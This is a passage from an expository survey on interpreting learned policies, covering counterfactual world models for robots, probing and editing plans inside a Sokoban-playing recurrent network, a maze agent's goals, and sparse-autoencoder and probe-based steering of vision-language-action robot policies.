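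For a real robot, someone also has to reproduce the scene in the simulator. A *world model* reduces this work. This network learns from recordings to predict what follows an action, often as video. *Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to revisit decisions in a robot's real attempts. The system returns to a recorded moment and has the policy propose other movements. For each proposal, the world model predicts three camera views and the positions of the robot's joints, and another model evaluates whether the predicted attempt succeeds. The search focuses mainly on promising branches and on decisions where the alternatives end differently.

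Luo and colleagues use these comparisons to train the policy, not to explain it. On three tasks with a real robot (pulling out a block, tossing a ball and tabletop curling), the success rate was about 11 to 12 percentage points higher than with the best competing method. After eight hours of training, the robot was better than the average human player at tossing and curling. The same comparisons could show a user which moment determined whether an attempt succeeded, though the researchers didn't test this.

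In Pearl's terms, however, this kind of rewinding leaves out abduction. It restores what the robot had seen up to the decision, but not the chance events that followed, so each branch is a new prediction. Rewound to the moment before the failed side grasp, an accurate model would give the top grasp a 70% chance of success, because it would not use the failure as evidence about the cup. That number is right for training a policy, which needs to do well on future cups, but may be wrong for explaining what happened to this one.

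*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) does include abduction. In its example, a robot pushes a red block, which hits a blue one. From how far the blocks move, the model infers hidden properties such as their mass and friction, along with the noise in that step. It then keeps these fixed and works out which objects would touch if the robot had grasped the red block instead. The resulting graph no longer includes the push, or perhaps the collision, and a user could see from it why the blue block would have stayed where it was.

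Yang and colleagues also prove that recordings alone determine the average effect of switching actions, but not how often the switch would do harm. In every row of the grasp table, for example, switching to the top grasp gains ten successes per 100 attempts, but it turns a success into a failure 0, 18 or 30 times, depending on the row. The missing information has to come from the model's assumptions about physics, so the team tests the model's predictions in a simulator, where it can run both actions from the same situation.

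Even the average effect can be wrong if the recordings leave out something that influenced both the choice of action and its result. This is a concern for robots that learn from human demonstrators, who also use information that no camera recorded. The recordings must also include examples of the alternative action. If the robot has always used a side grasp in a certain situation, the model has to extrapolate to predict what a top grasp would do there.

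Counterfactual questions involve such unfamiliar situations because they concern actions the robot did not take. Luo and colleagues warn that prediction errors can then build up over an imagined attempt, or that the policy can learn to rely on these errors, using movements that succeed only in the predicted video. They correct the world model during training with new attempts by the real robot. The higher success rates suggest that the imagined branches were accurate enough to be useful on average.

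An explanation of one past failure is harder to check than a predicted success rate. If a model predicts that 70 of 100 top grasps will succeed, we can have the robot make 100 top grasps and count the successes. But a model based on any row of the grasp table could pass that test and still be wrong about whether a top grasp would have held the cup that fell.

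## Reading a plan inside a network that plays Sokoban

The methods in the previous section work out what another action would have led to, but they mostly use a model outside the policy. A policy may also contain its own predictions about where its actions lead. If it uses them to choose its route, the best answer to "Why this route?" is the plan itself, as long as someone can find it in the network's activations. Some of the best evidence that this is possible comes from a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

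### Sokoban and the DRC network

In Sokoban, the player moves around a small walled grid and must push four boxes onto four targets. The player can push a box but not pull it, so some mistakes are permanent. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there. Even pushing a box onto the nearest target can make the level unsolvable if it blocks the only corridor to another target.

Programs that plan usually contain a model of the rules and a search procedure that tries out sequences of moves in advance. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network that had neither. Their Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) keeps a grid of activations laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. Each layer updates a square's numbers using those of the squares around it. The version that later studies examined most has three layers, each with 32 numbers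 per square. The three layers run three times before every move, and each round is called a *tick*. The network carries its activations over to the next move, so it can continue an unfinished computation. It was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 10 for solving a level, 1 for getting a box onto a target and −1 for taking one off, and a small penalty for every step.

After a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of new levels. A rival with a built-in procedure for simulating future moves solved 84%.

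### Plans and reflexes

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to handle unfamiliar levels, learn from relatively little experience and perform better with more time to compute, and the DRC network did all three. Giving it extra computing time by making it stand still for a few steps at the start raised its success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%.

A network could produce much of the same behaviour with reflexes, which are rules that choose a good next move from the present board without computing anything about later moves. A long series of good reflexes looks purposeful because each move makes sense given the one before. Extra time could also help such a network if it needs several ticks to carry information from one side of the board to the other.

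*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a network that plays Sokoban plans internally. The researchers count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They trained their own DRC network, which solved 97.3% of new levels. To test the three conditions, they probed its activations for plans, tracked how those plans changed from tick to tick, and edited them.

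### An arrow on every square

The researchers first had to guess what a plan might consist of. They chose two quantities for every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left or right, or "never" if the event doesn't happen again in the episode. Because these values depend on what the agent does later, the researchers ran 3,000 episodes to the end and then labelled every step.

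For each square, a probe calculates a score for every value k:

score_k = w_k · g

Here g is the list of 32 activations that one layer holds for the square, and w_k is a list of 32 learned weights. The probe predicts the value with the highest score. The table shows how well probes on the network's middle layer did on levels they had not trained on. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false arrows and missed ones. It is averaged over the five values because "never" is right for most squares, so a probe that always predicted it would otherwise score well. As a baseline, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the board itself.

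| Quantity | Network, one square | Board, one square | Network, 3 × 3 squares | Board, 3 × 3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next approach | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Next push of a box | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

One square of the board contains almost no information about future pushes, so the one-square baseline is easy to beat. The 3 × 3 baseline is a fairer comparison, and the probe that reads the network still scores much higher. Its scores hardly improve when it also reads the neighbouring squares, so the network seems to store the arrow for a square at that square.

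The small size of the probes matters because the game and the trained agent are both deterministic. The board and the agent's memory together determine every future move, so a large enough probe could learn to compute the moves itself. A probe with 160 weights that reads a single square can't do that, so the network must have done most of the computation.

Bush and colleagues also tested a rival idea, that the network stores a list of moves such as "left, left, up, right". They trained probes to predict the agent's move one to ten steps ahead. These probes used all of a layer's activations but did only slightly better than probes given the board instead. If the network has a plan, it resembles a map with arrows on it, and the order of the moves follows from where the agent and the boxes are.

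### From a first guess to a finished route

When the researchers drew the decoded arrows at successive ticks, chains of arrows grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the first arrows traced a route for a box down a corridor to the nearest target. This route was short but impossible, because the box would have blocked the corridor and the agent could not have got behind it to push it further. Over the next ticks, the arrows changed to a longer route that worked.

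Bush and colleagues take such changes as signs that the agent evaluates its plans. But the examples come from levels they designed to make plans easy to see, and a network could also replace a crude first guess with a better one without comparing the two. They also took more systematic measurements over 1,000 episodes in which the agent had to stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The arrows became more accurate over those ticks, which shows that the network refines its plan, but not that it compares alternative plans.

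### Sending the agent the long way round

The arrows might still be a by-product that plays no part in choosing moves. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues wrote new arrows into the network. The weights that a probe uses to recognise a value also serve as a direction in which to push the activations:

g′ = g + w_k

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent took the short route when they didn't intervene. They then edited its internal plan by adding "never" to squares on the short route and one arrow at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size in random directions.

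| Edited layer | Agent's route, probe direction | Agent's route, random direction | Box's route, probe direction | Box's route, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Middle | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Last | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits worked surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. Their results also varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points for the agent's route, so a single random direction would have been a poor baseline. The probe directions did clearly better in most cases, though their advantage was modest for the box's route in the first layer.

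Edits could also improve the agent's play. In another 200 levels, the agent had to move a box away from the nearest target to keep a corridor open. It solved none of these levels at its normal speed and most with extra computing time. Writing in the correct arrow let it solve some without the extra time, though success depended on which layer the researchers edited.

### A harder test on ordinary levels

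All these levels were simple and made for the experiment. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024) used similar probes on another DRC network and tried to change single moves at 24,000 moments in difficult standard levels. In the table's "best case", an edit counts as successful if it worked for at least one alternative direction, excluding directions that would obviously have trapped the box.

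| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that changed the move as intended | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 0.86 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent | 0.72 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 0.74 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 0.54 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box was right fairly often, but editing the activations along its direction changed almost nothing. A researcher with only the F1 scores might have concluded that the agent chooses its moves by first deciding which box comes next. A claim about a plan therefore needs a probe followed by an intervention, which tests whether changing the decoded information changes the behaviour. A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the network may use the same information in a form the probe captured badly.

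The 7.1% for the agent's own direction is far below the 90% or more that Bush and colleagues achieved, which may be because the tests differ. In the handcrafted levels, the agent first had to walk to the boxes, and the researchers edited several squares at every step. In an ordinary level, the agent spends much of its time pushing boxes, and while it does, the arrows for the boxes determine where it goes.

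The edits also seldom lasted. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped enforcing a bad plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. A plan decoded at one moment is therefore a good forecast (the box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead), but the network can still change it.

### Walking in circles

Decoded plans can explain behaviour that a user could not understand from the board alone. For example, the DRC agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward.

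Taufeeque and colleagues found that the circles give the network time to finish its plan. Most began within the first five steps of a level. The decoded plan was worse than usual at the start of a circle, with an F1 score of 0.51 compared with 0.68 at similar moments elsewhere, and it improved faster during the circle than at other times. Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with standing still for the same number of steps, the agent followed its original path for at least 30 steps afterward in at least 60% of levels.

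They also found that six extra steps of thinking time raised the success rate by 4.7% by giving the agent time to complete its plan. In the levels that it solved only with this extra time, the agent had otherwise pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

### How the arrows spread

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then examined the weights that produce the arrows. The network's three layers have 96 *channels* in total, each holding one number per square. They found that 59 of these channels represent planned movements directly, so they can be read without a probe. If a channel for "right" is strongly active at a square, a box on that square will go right.

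The network builds a path in several steps:

1. Weights that respond to the picture of the board activate a few squares next to the boxes and targets.
2. Other weights copy an active "right" to the next square along, forwards from a box or backwards from a target, so the path grows with each update. A separate set of weights makes turns. These are weaker, so a path continues straight ahead when it can.
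3. Walls produce negative activations. The weights that extend a path also carry these negative values back along it, which erases the dead end and lets another path grow.
4. Where two paths compete at a square, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the strongest remains.

The team tested this account by altering parts of the network. Erasing what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the success rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. The difference in group size does not fully explain this gap, because erasing a random 37 of the 59 still lowered the rate by 41.3%. In one level, the researchers made the negative activations at a wall positive, and the plan went through the wall. In another, they removed the weights that let two directions suppress each other, and two equally good routes both stayed active.

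The account also led to a way of improving the agent that an explanation fitted only to past behaviour would not have revealed. If the path-extending weights build the plan, strengthening them should stabilise longer paths. Multiplying them by 1.4 helped a network trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level.

Direct edits to the channels changed the agent's move more often than edits along the probes did. The rates were 53.2% compared with 20.7% for the agent's direction, and 86.3% compared with 82.5% for boxes. The researchers conclude that the probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The poor result for the agent's direction in the earlier study was therefore partly due to the probe.

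This is much stronger evidence of evaluation than pictures of changing arrows, since a path loses its activation because of where it leads. The evaluation is still limited. In the 2024 study, the team looked for a stored estimate of how good each plan was and found none, and they concluded with low confidence that the network does not search explicitly among alternatives. According to the later account, the network can still prefer short routes because a shorter path usually connects a box to its target first and then suppresses competing paths. Whether to call this search is partly a matter of definition. The account also has gaps, including 21 channels that nobody could label.

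### The cheese and the corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines an agent's goals, meaning where it is trying to go, rather than its plan for getting there. Other researchers had trained the network to find a piece of cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, much as the CoinRun agent ran past the coin after researchers had moved it. Three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, correctly predicted the network's choice in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always predicting the cheese.

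About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels were active at the position of the cheese. The team replaced their activations with those from another maze. This changed the agent's preferred move at the fork between cheese and corner in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze, as if the cheese were there.

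The control was partial. The agent sometimes ignored the false cheese, as it sometimes ignored real cheese, and moving the real cheese redirected it more reliably than the false cheese did. Mini and colleagues infer that the network also tracks cheese in ways they did not find.

None of this shows that the maze network plans. It might compute only the next step towards the cheese at each move, and a false cheese would still redirect it. The Sokoban edits reveal little about what the agent was trying to achieve, because they changed its route but it still put every box on a target. If an agent had learned during training to put boxes in a particular corner that always contained the targets, its arrows could look just as orderly. Telling these two goals apart would require moving the targets.

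The two kinds of evidence answer different questions that a user might ask. If a robot arm swerves around a kettle and carries a cup to the wrong tray, an accurate account of its planned path explains why it swerved but not why it chose that tray.

### Beyond the grid

Sokoban makes this research unusually easy. The DRC network has a place for every square of the board, so the researchers knew where to look for each arrow. There are only four directions, the rules are the same everywhere on the board, and nothing moves unless the agent moves it. The game's records give the exact label for every square. A failed experiment takes only a fraction of a second.

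Bush and colleagues found similar plans in an ordinary image network without recurrence, where the arrows formed from layer to layer instead of from tick to tick. In a small version of Pac-Man, however, they found little sign of the arrows they had used in Sokoban. Ghosts chase the agent in this game, so a plan for the whole episode would soon be out of date. Probes worked better when they predicted only the next 16 steps, but the scores were still fairly low, and the researchers suspect that the quantities they probed for only correlate with those the agent uses to plan.

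A robot arm doesn't move on a grid, and its route may exist only as a smooth series of joint positions that the policy computes half a second at a time. Bush and colleagues expect that in simulated bodies with continuous movements, researchers would have to probe all of a layer's activations together, because no part of the network corresponds to a particular place. Researchers would also have to guess what the plan consists of. Arrows on squares are an obvious guess in Sokoban, but a plan for carrying a cup could be about positions, forces, contacts or subtasks, and a probe might fail only because the guess was wrong. Probes on vision-language-action models, which a later section covers, have mostly looked for simpler things than a route.

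Two studies from 2026 apply probing in larger settings. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* examines language models fine-tuned to write plans. Probes could read from the activations whether an action was allowed in the current situation, most clearly from the middle layers onwards. This resembles the part of the Sokoban network that stops a path at a wall. A planner needs this knowledge of the rules, but a model could have it without looking further ahead than the next action.

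*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies probes to driving policies, which are closer to robots than a Sokoban player is. It looks for the car's own planned movement and for predictions about the vehicles around it. Reading both could help explain a bad manoeuvre, since a car may plan sensibly around a wrong prediction that another driver will give way. To establish that the prediction caused the manoeuvre, researchers would have to change the prediction inside the network, as Bush and colleagues did with the arrows, and see how the car then drives.

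## Finding meaningful features inside robot-arm policies

A probe finds only what a researcher looks for, so several groups have adopted another tool from language-model research, the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). An SAE represents a network's activations using a few features from a large learned set. Researchers then have to work out what each feature stands for.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

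A layer of a network seems to represent many more concepts than it has numbers. It can do this if each concept is a direction, a pattern across many of the numbers, and the patterns overlap. Researchers call this *superposition*. Any single number then takes part in many concepts and is hard to interpret, so an SAE tries to separate the patterns again. *Llama Scope* (2024), which extracted millions of features from a language model, gives the standard equations:

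z = ReLU(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

Here h is the list of activations and z lists how strongly each feature is active. ReLU turns negative values into zeros. The second equation uses the features to compute ĥ, a reconstruction of h. Training reduces the error ‖h − ĥ‖² while penalising active features, so that most entries of z are zero. Most of the robot studies below drop the penalty and instead keep only the strongest features, usually 64. Each feature i has a direction dᵢ, which is a column of W_dec, and adds zᵢ · dᵢ to the reconstruction.

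In a language model, a researcher can name a feature by reading the passages that activate it or by using the logit lens. The usual test is to add the feature's direction to the activations and read what the model writes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a "politeness" feature that changes the style of the answers. Anthropic ran this test with a Golden Gate Bridge feature in its model Claude, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

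The equations also work for a robot policy, since its activations are numbers too. Naming a feature is harder, because the examples that activate it are moments in a rollout. A feature that is active whenever the gripper is above a bowl might represent the bowl, the gripper's height, the pause before a grasp or the third second of the task, and all four may occur together in every demonstration. Testing the name is also harder, because steering the feature produces a movement, and someone has to decide whether that movement fits the name.

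### Neurons labelled with words

Häon and colleagues avoided SAEs because training them takes a lot of data, and labelled single neurons instead. Part of each layer outputs a weighted sum of fixed directions, one per neuron:

output = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · wᵢ

The weights fᵢ depend on the input x, but each direction wᵢ is fixed, so the logit lens can list the words closest to it. A neuron counted as interpretable if at least four of its top 30 words shared a pattern. Such neurons were about as common in π0, the predecessor of π0.5, as in the image-and-text model it started from, so robot training had preserved most of the vocabulary.

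To steer the model, the researchers held a group of neurons at a fixed value. In simulation, OpenVLA's arm moved 27.73% further on average with the "fast" group than with the "slow" group. They also tested a real UR5 arm controlled by a version of π0 they had trained on demonstrations of varying height and speed. Fixing the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and fixing the "slow" neurons produced the smallest predicted movements, but the "high" and "fast" neurons had little effect. The researchers suggest that the model may already represent its normal movement as high and fast. Fixing random neurons also had little effect, so the words were at least partly informative about what the neurons do.

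Häon and colleagues warn that a word can still mislead, since a "slow" group may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". When Jin and colleagues tried the method on another robot, with neurons for "red" and "yellow", the arm did not consistently move towards chips of the matching colour, and writing the colour in the instruction worked better.

### General features and memorised scenes

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained SAEs on π0.5 and OpenVLA and looked at when each feature was active. Some features responded to the same event, such as a grasp, in many different tasks. Others stayed active through most of a few similar episodes, as if they had memorised a scene. The researchers labelled 30 features by hand and fitted a formula to sort the rest. For policies trained on LIBERO it is

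P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89·o + 1.80·c + 0.52·a − 0.36·ℓ)

where σ converts any number to a probability. In the episodes where the feature is active at all, o is how often it switches on, a is its average peak strength, and ℓ is the share of the episode that each active period lasts. The coverage c is the share of all episodes in which the feature appears.

By this formula, 98.4% of the features in one layer of π0.5 were memorised. For a version trained on DROID, a larger and more varied set of real-robot demonstrations, the average across layers was 89%. The researchers put more weight on the difference between datasets than on the percentages, but they fitted a separate formula for DROID, so the two datasets were not measured in the same way.

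The formula also gives higher scores to features for events that repeat within an episode. If we ignore the two smaller terms, a feature that switches on exactly once in every episode scores −4.20 + 1.89 + 1.80 = −0.51, which is a 38% probability of being general, so it counts as memorised. A feature for a rare object would score even lower. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that some features with a general meaning are misclassified as memorised. The high percentages fit other evidence that these policies memorise, but they don't measure how much of a policy's behaviour comes from memory.

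Their steering results are closer to the language-model precedent. One feature was active when the hand was lined up above an object, just before the grasp. When the researchers added its direction throughout a rollout, the arm went to the object and hovered there. Another feature was active while the arm carried something to its goal. When they added that feature's direction, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to the goal, pushing the basket out of the way in one task. Each feature's name predicted the arm's behaviour across three tasks. A viewer who knew the first feature's name could understand why the arm hovered without grasping.

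*Beyond Task Success* (2026) reuses these statistics and divides general features into those that reflect the current phase of a task and those that indicate what comes next. A feature that activates before a later phase begins would be more useful for explaining a route.

### Starting from the movement

Swann and colleagues chose features by their activation patterns and then compared them with video, one at a time. Jin and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They first located important moments in the robot's movement, without looking at the network, and then searched for features that changed at those moments. Their method has three steps before any test:

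1. **Keyframes.** An algorithm reduces the path of the robot's hand to the fewest points that still describe it, so that straight lines between the points stay within a set distance of the real path. LIBERO rollouts give about four to seven points each.
2. **Event clusters.** The program groups similar keyframes from different rollouts of a task by what the camera shows, the state of the hand and how far the rollout has progressed. Position alone would confuse a grasp with a release in nearly the same place. Only groups that appear in at least half of the rollouts count as events.
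3. **Ranking.** Every feature gets a score for how sharply its activation changes around the events.

The score compares a feature's activation from five steps before a keyframe at time t to five steps after it with three shapes, which are a brief pulse, a step up and a step down:

s = max(0, Σ q(δ) · z(t + δ)), with δ running from −5 to 5

The researchers shift and scale each shape q so that its values add up to zero and their squares add up to one. A feature that jumps from 0 to 1 at the keyframe scores about 1.65 on the step-up shape, while one that stays at 10 throughout scores 0. The program averages the scores over keyframes, rollouts and events to rank the features.

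An image-and-text model also described some of the events in short phrases, but the ranking did not use these descriptions. The method therefore names events but not features. It also misses anything that doesn't change the hand's path, such as an object slipping in the gripper.

### An accurate copy that fails the task

Before removing features, Jin and colleagues checked whether the SAE's reconstruction, ĥ, was good enough to run the robot. They replaced one layer's activations with ĥ and let the policy act. "Variance explained" is the share of the variation in the activations that ĥ captures.

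| Where the SAE was | Variance explained | Success with original activations | Success with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 (last) | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | 96.3–99.6% | 96.8% | 95.8–97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 95.9–99.7% | 96.4% | 95.8–97.2% |

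OpenVLA could not complete a single task with a reconstruction that captured 99.9% of the variance, while less accurate reconstructions did not harm π0.5. Jin and colleagues attribute this difference to how the two models output movements. In OpenVLA, a small error can change which of 256 bins the model selects, and that mistake affects the selections that follow and the next camera image. Failed rollouts typically ended with the arm almost still, so the image stopped changing and the policy kept outputting no movement. In π0.5, a small error usually changes the movement only slightly.

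*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) supports this account. It also reports 0% success from OpenVLA at every layer except the last, but 99.2% from OpenVLA-OFT, the later variant that outputs continuous numbers.

The variance of a layer's activations is also a poor measure of their effect on the arm's movement. Suppose the activations vary along two directions, one with a variance of 1,000 that has no effect on the movement, and one with a variance of 1 that controls when the gripper closes. A reconstruction that keeps only the first direction still explains 99.9% of the variance. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) therefore weights each error by its estimated effect on the policy's actions. Reconstructions trained with this weighting explained less of the variance but better preserved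 the probabilities of the recorded actions.

Averaging can lose important information too. π0.5 plans 50 actions at once, and its action expert represents each one with an action token that has its own activations. Grant and colleagues trained some SAEs on the activations of individual tokens and others on the average over all tokens, then ran five models using the reconstructed activations.

| Model | Success, SAE on each token | Success, SAE on the average |
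|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| SmolVLA | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |

In π0.5, the average no longer distinguishes approaching an object from handling it or finishing the task. In a related test, the averaged reconstruction still explained over 95% of the variance, but success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. SmolVLA was unaffected and X-VLA improved, so a finding about one robot policy may not hold for another. The effect also depends on how the reconstruction is inserted. When Grant and colleagues added it to the original activations instead of replacing them, OpenVLA-OFT no longer collapsed.

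These results affect how far we can trust explanations built from SAE features. If a policy fails when its activations are replaced with the SAE's reconstruction, the features are missing information the policy needs, and an explanation based only on those features will miss it too.

### Removing one feature at a time

To avoid damaging the policy in this way, Jin and colleagues changed only the contribution of the feature under test and kept the part of the activations that the SAE had missed:

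h′ = h + (α − 1) · zᵢ · dᵢ

Setting α to 1 changes nothing, setting it to 0 removes the feature, and setting it above 1 amplifies the feature. They removed the top five features of each ranking in OpenVLA and the top three in π0.5, one by one, for the whole rollout. The table shows the average success rates after removing the top features from their event ranking, the features that were most active over the whole task, and randomly chosen features.

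| Where the feature was | Nothing removed | Event ranking | Most active | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 5 | 96.8% | 96.0% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

In OpenVLA, removing an event-aligned feature lowered performance by 19.2 percentage points on average, with three of the five features responsible for nearly all of the drop. Removing features that were merely very active had a much smaller effect. Searching for features that line up with events in the robot's movement therefore helped to find ones the policy depends on.

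The features in π0.5's backbone still matter, even though removing them one at a time had little effect. When the researchers removed 16 random active features together from its first layer, success on the Goal suite fell from 97.8% to 8.0%. Removing 16 near the end of the backbone made almost no difference, probably because edits there reach fewer layers of the action expert. Swann and colleagues made the arm hover by adding one feature's direction in layer 5, where removing single features did nothing. The policy may work without a feature because other features carry the same information, but adding a strong signal in that feature's direction can still change behaviour.

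The action expert's performance collapsed when any of its important features were removed, regardless of how the researchers had ranked them. Grant and colleagues saw something similar in the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T, where at least 40% of the single-feature removals they tried lowered success by 50 percentage points or more in most layers. In three other models, fewer than 10% of removals had that effect in almost every layer.

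### What an unnamed feature explains

To help explain a grasp, a feature should affect grasping more than it affects everything else. If success falls from 96% to 0% when we remove a feature, the policy clearly depends on it, but it may need that feature for every action, just as a computer needs its power cable whatever program it is running.

Jin and colleagues tested this by choosing features that each responded to an event in one task, then suppressing each feature both in that task and in an unrelated one. In OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 points on the feature's own task and 17.3 on the other. In π0.5's action expert, where they suppressed features only partly to avoid a total collapse, the drops were 24.0 and 26.9 points. The features may serve skills that all the tasks need, such as reaching and releasing, or they may just be parts that the policy can't work without.

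A second test compared the features with other directions in the activations. Editing the last layer of the action expert along the selected SAE feature lowered success from 99.0% to 77.0%. Edits of the same size lowered it to 79.5% along a direction from principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that isn't designed to find meaningful features, and to 89.0% along a random direction. The SAE feature was the most disruptive, but not by enough to suggest that it is a special unit in the policy's computation.

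The features also depend on the training run. SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points shared at most two of their top five features. An explanation that cites "feature 846" therefore relies on how one SAE divides up the activations, and another may divide them differently.

Varying when a feature was removed gave somewhat more specific results. In 12 tasks, removing a feature from the action expert for the whole rollout gave a success rate of 16.7%. The rate was 83.9% when the feature was removed only for the last ten steps before completion, and 58.3% when it was removed for 30 earlier steps in which it was very active. Such tests can show when in a task a feature matters, which helps explain why a robot makes a particular movement at a particular moment.

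The most informative results came from measuring the movement itself. Jin and colleagues scaled six features in the action expert of π0.5 in each of two bowl tasks. Amplifying one feature by a factor of 1.5 made the arm lift the bowl 7.2 cm higher on average, and amplifying another in the second task made it lift the bowl 6.1 cm higher. The arm still succeeded in all 20 trials with the first feature amplified and all 30 with the second. The second feature came from the random sample, so finding it did not require the event ranking.

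These were the best of 12 features, so the effects would probably be smaller in a further test. In a separate experiment with different features, amplification raised a bowl by only 0.9 cm, and it lifted a milk carton no higher than amplifying a random feature did. With an unrelated instruction, the bowl feature didn't increase the lift. The feature seems to adjust a lift the policy is already performing rather than cause one.

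A feature without a name can still help explain a robot's behaviour if its effect is specific and predictable. "Amplifying this feature raises the lift by about seven centimetres and leaves the rest of the task intact" would be a better explanation than the label "lifting" on an untested feature. "Removing this feature makes the arm fail" is much less informative. A developer can use it to decide where to look, but a user who asks why the arm swerved around a kettle learns nothing from it.

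Single features also can't easily separate an object from the place where it always stood during training. Grant and colleagues therefore replaced all the activations in part of a network with those from another rollout. The next section describes this experiment.

### Choosing the quantity first

We can avoid the naming problem by deciding in advance what to look for, as we do with a probe. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) defines the robot equivalent of a language model's concept as any single number that depends on the physical state. The height of a cup above the table would qualify, and we can define it without using a word from the model's vocabulary.

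Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, train a probe of this kind and use it for steering. The probe predicts a quantity ξ̂ from a layer's average activations x:

ξ̂ = w · x + b

If the prediction lies above a chosen maximum, the controller adds the smallest change that brings it back to the limit:

u = (ξ_max − ξ̂) · w / ‖w‖²

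If the probe predicts a lift of 12 cm and the limit is 10 cm, the formula shifts the activations just far enough for the probe to read 10 cm. If the prediction is already within the limit, the formula leaves them unchanged. This makes the method gentler than adding a fixed direction at every step, but it guarantees only that the probe's reading stays within the limit, not that the actual lift does.

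The researchers tried this with π0.5 on real robots. In one test, a robot had to pick up a full coffee mug by the handle, because grasping the rim puts a gripper finger in the coffee. In two other tests, it had to choose a banana over a metal fork for a blender, and a glass bowl over a plastic one for an oven. The table shows how often the robot made the preferred choice in 50 attempts.

| Method | Mug by the handle | Banana, not fork | Glass, not plastic |
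|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 14% | 52% | 48% |
| Changed instruction | 46% | 40% | 62% |
| Word-labelled neurons (Häon and colleagues) | 38% | 64% | 94% |
| Probe and controller | 74% | 100% | 100% |

The results favour choosing the quantity first, though the method has an advantage over the neurons because it learns from labelled rollouts of the same task. A direction that separates banana rollouts from fork rollouts might also represent the colour yellow rather than anything related to safety. Buurmeijer and colleagues stress that their method doesn't guarantee safety, and an arm that grasps the rim in a quarter of attempts still often puts a finger in the coffee.

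### Features with more than one dimension

An SAE feature is a single direction with a strength, which suits a concept that is more or less present. The position of a robot's hand needs three numbers, and an SAE tends to split it into many features that each cover a small region. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* gives each feature g a short list of numbers z_g, usually three, and a matching block of directions D_g:

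ĥ = Σ z_g · D_g

The length of z_g shows how strongly the feature is present, and its direction can show where the hand is or which way the gripper faces. Such features can have more precise names because one feature can cover a range of positions or a family of related objects.

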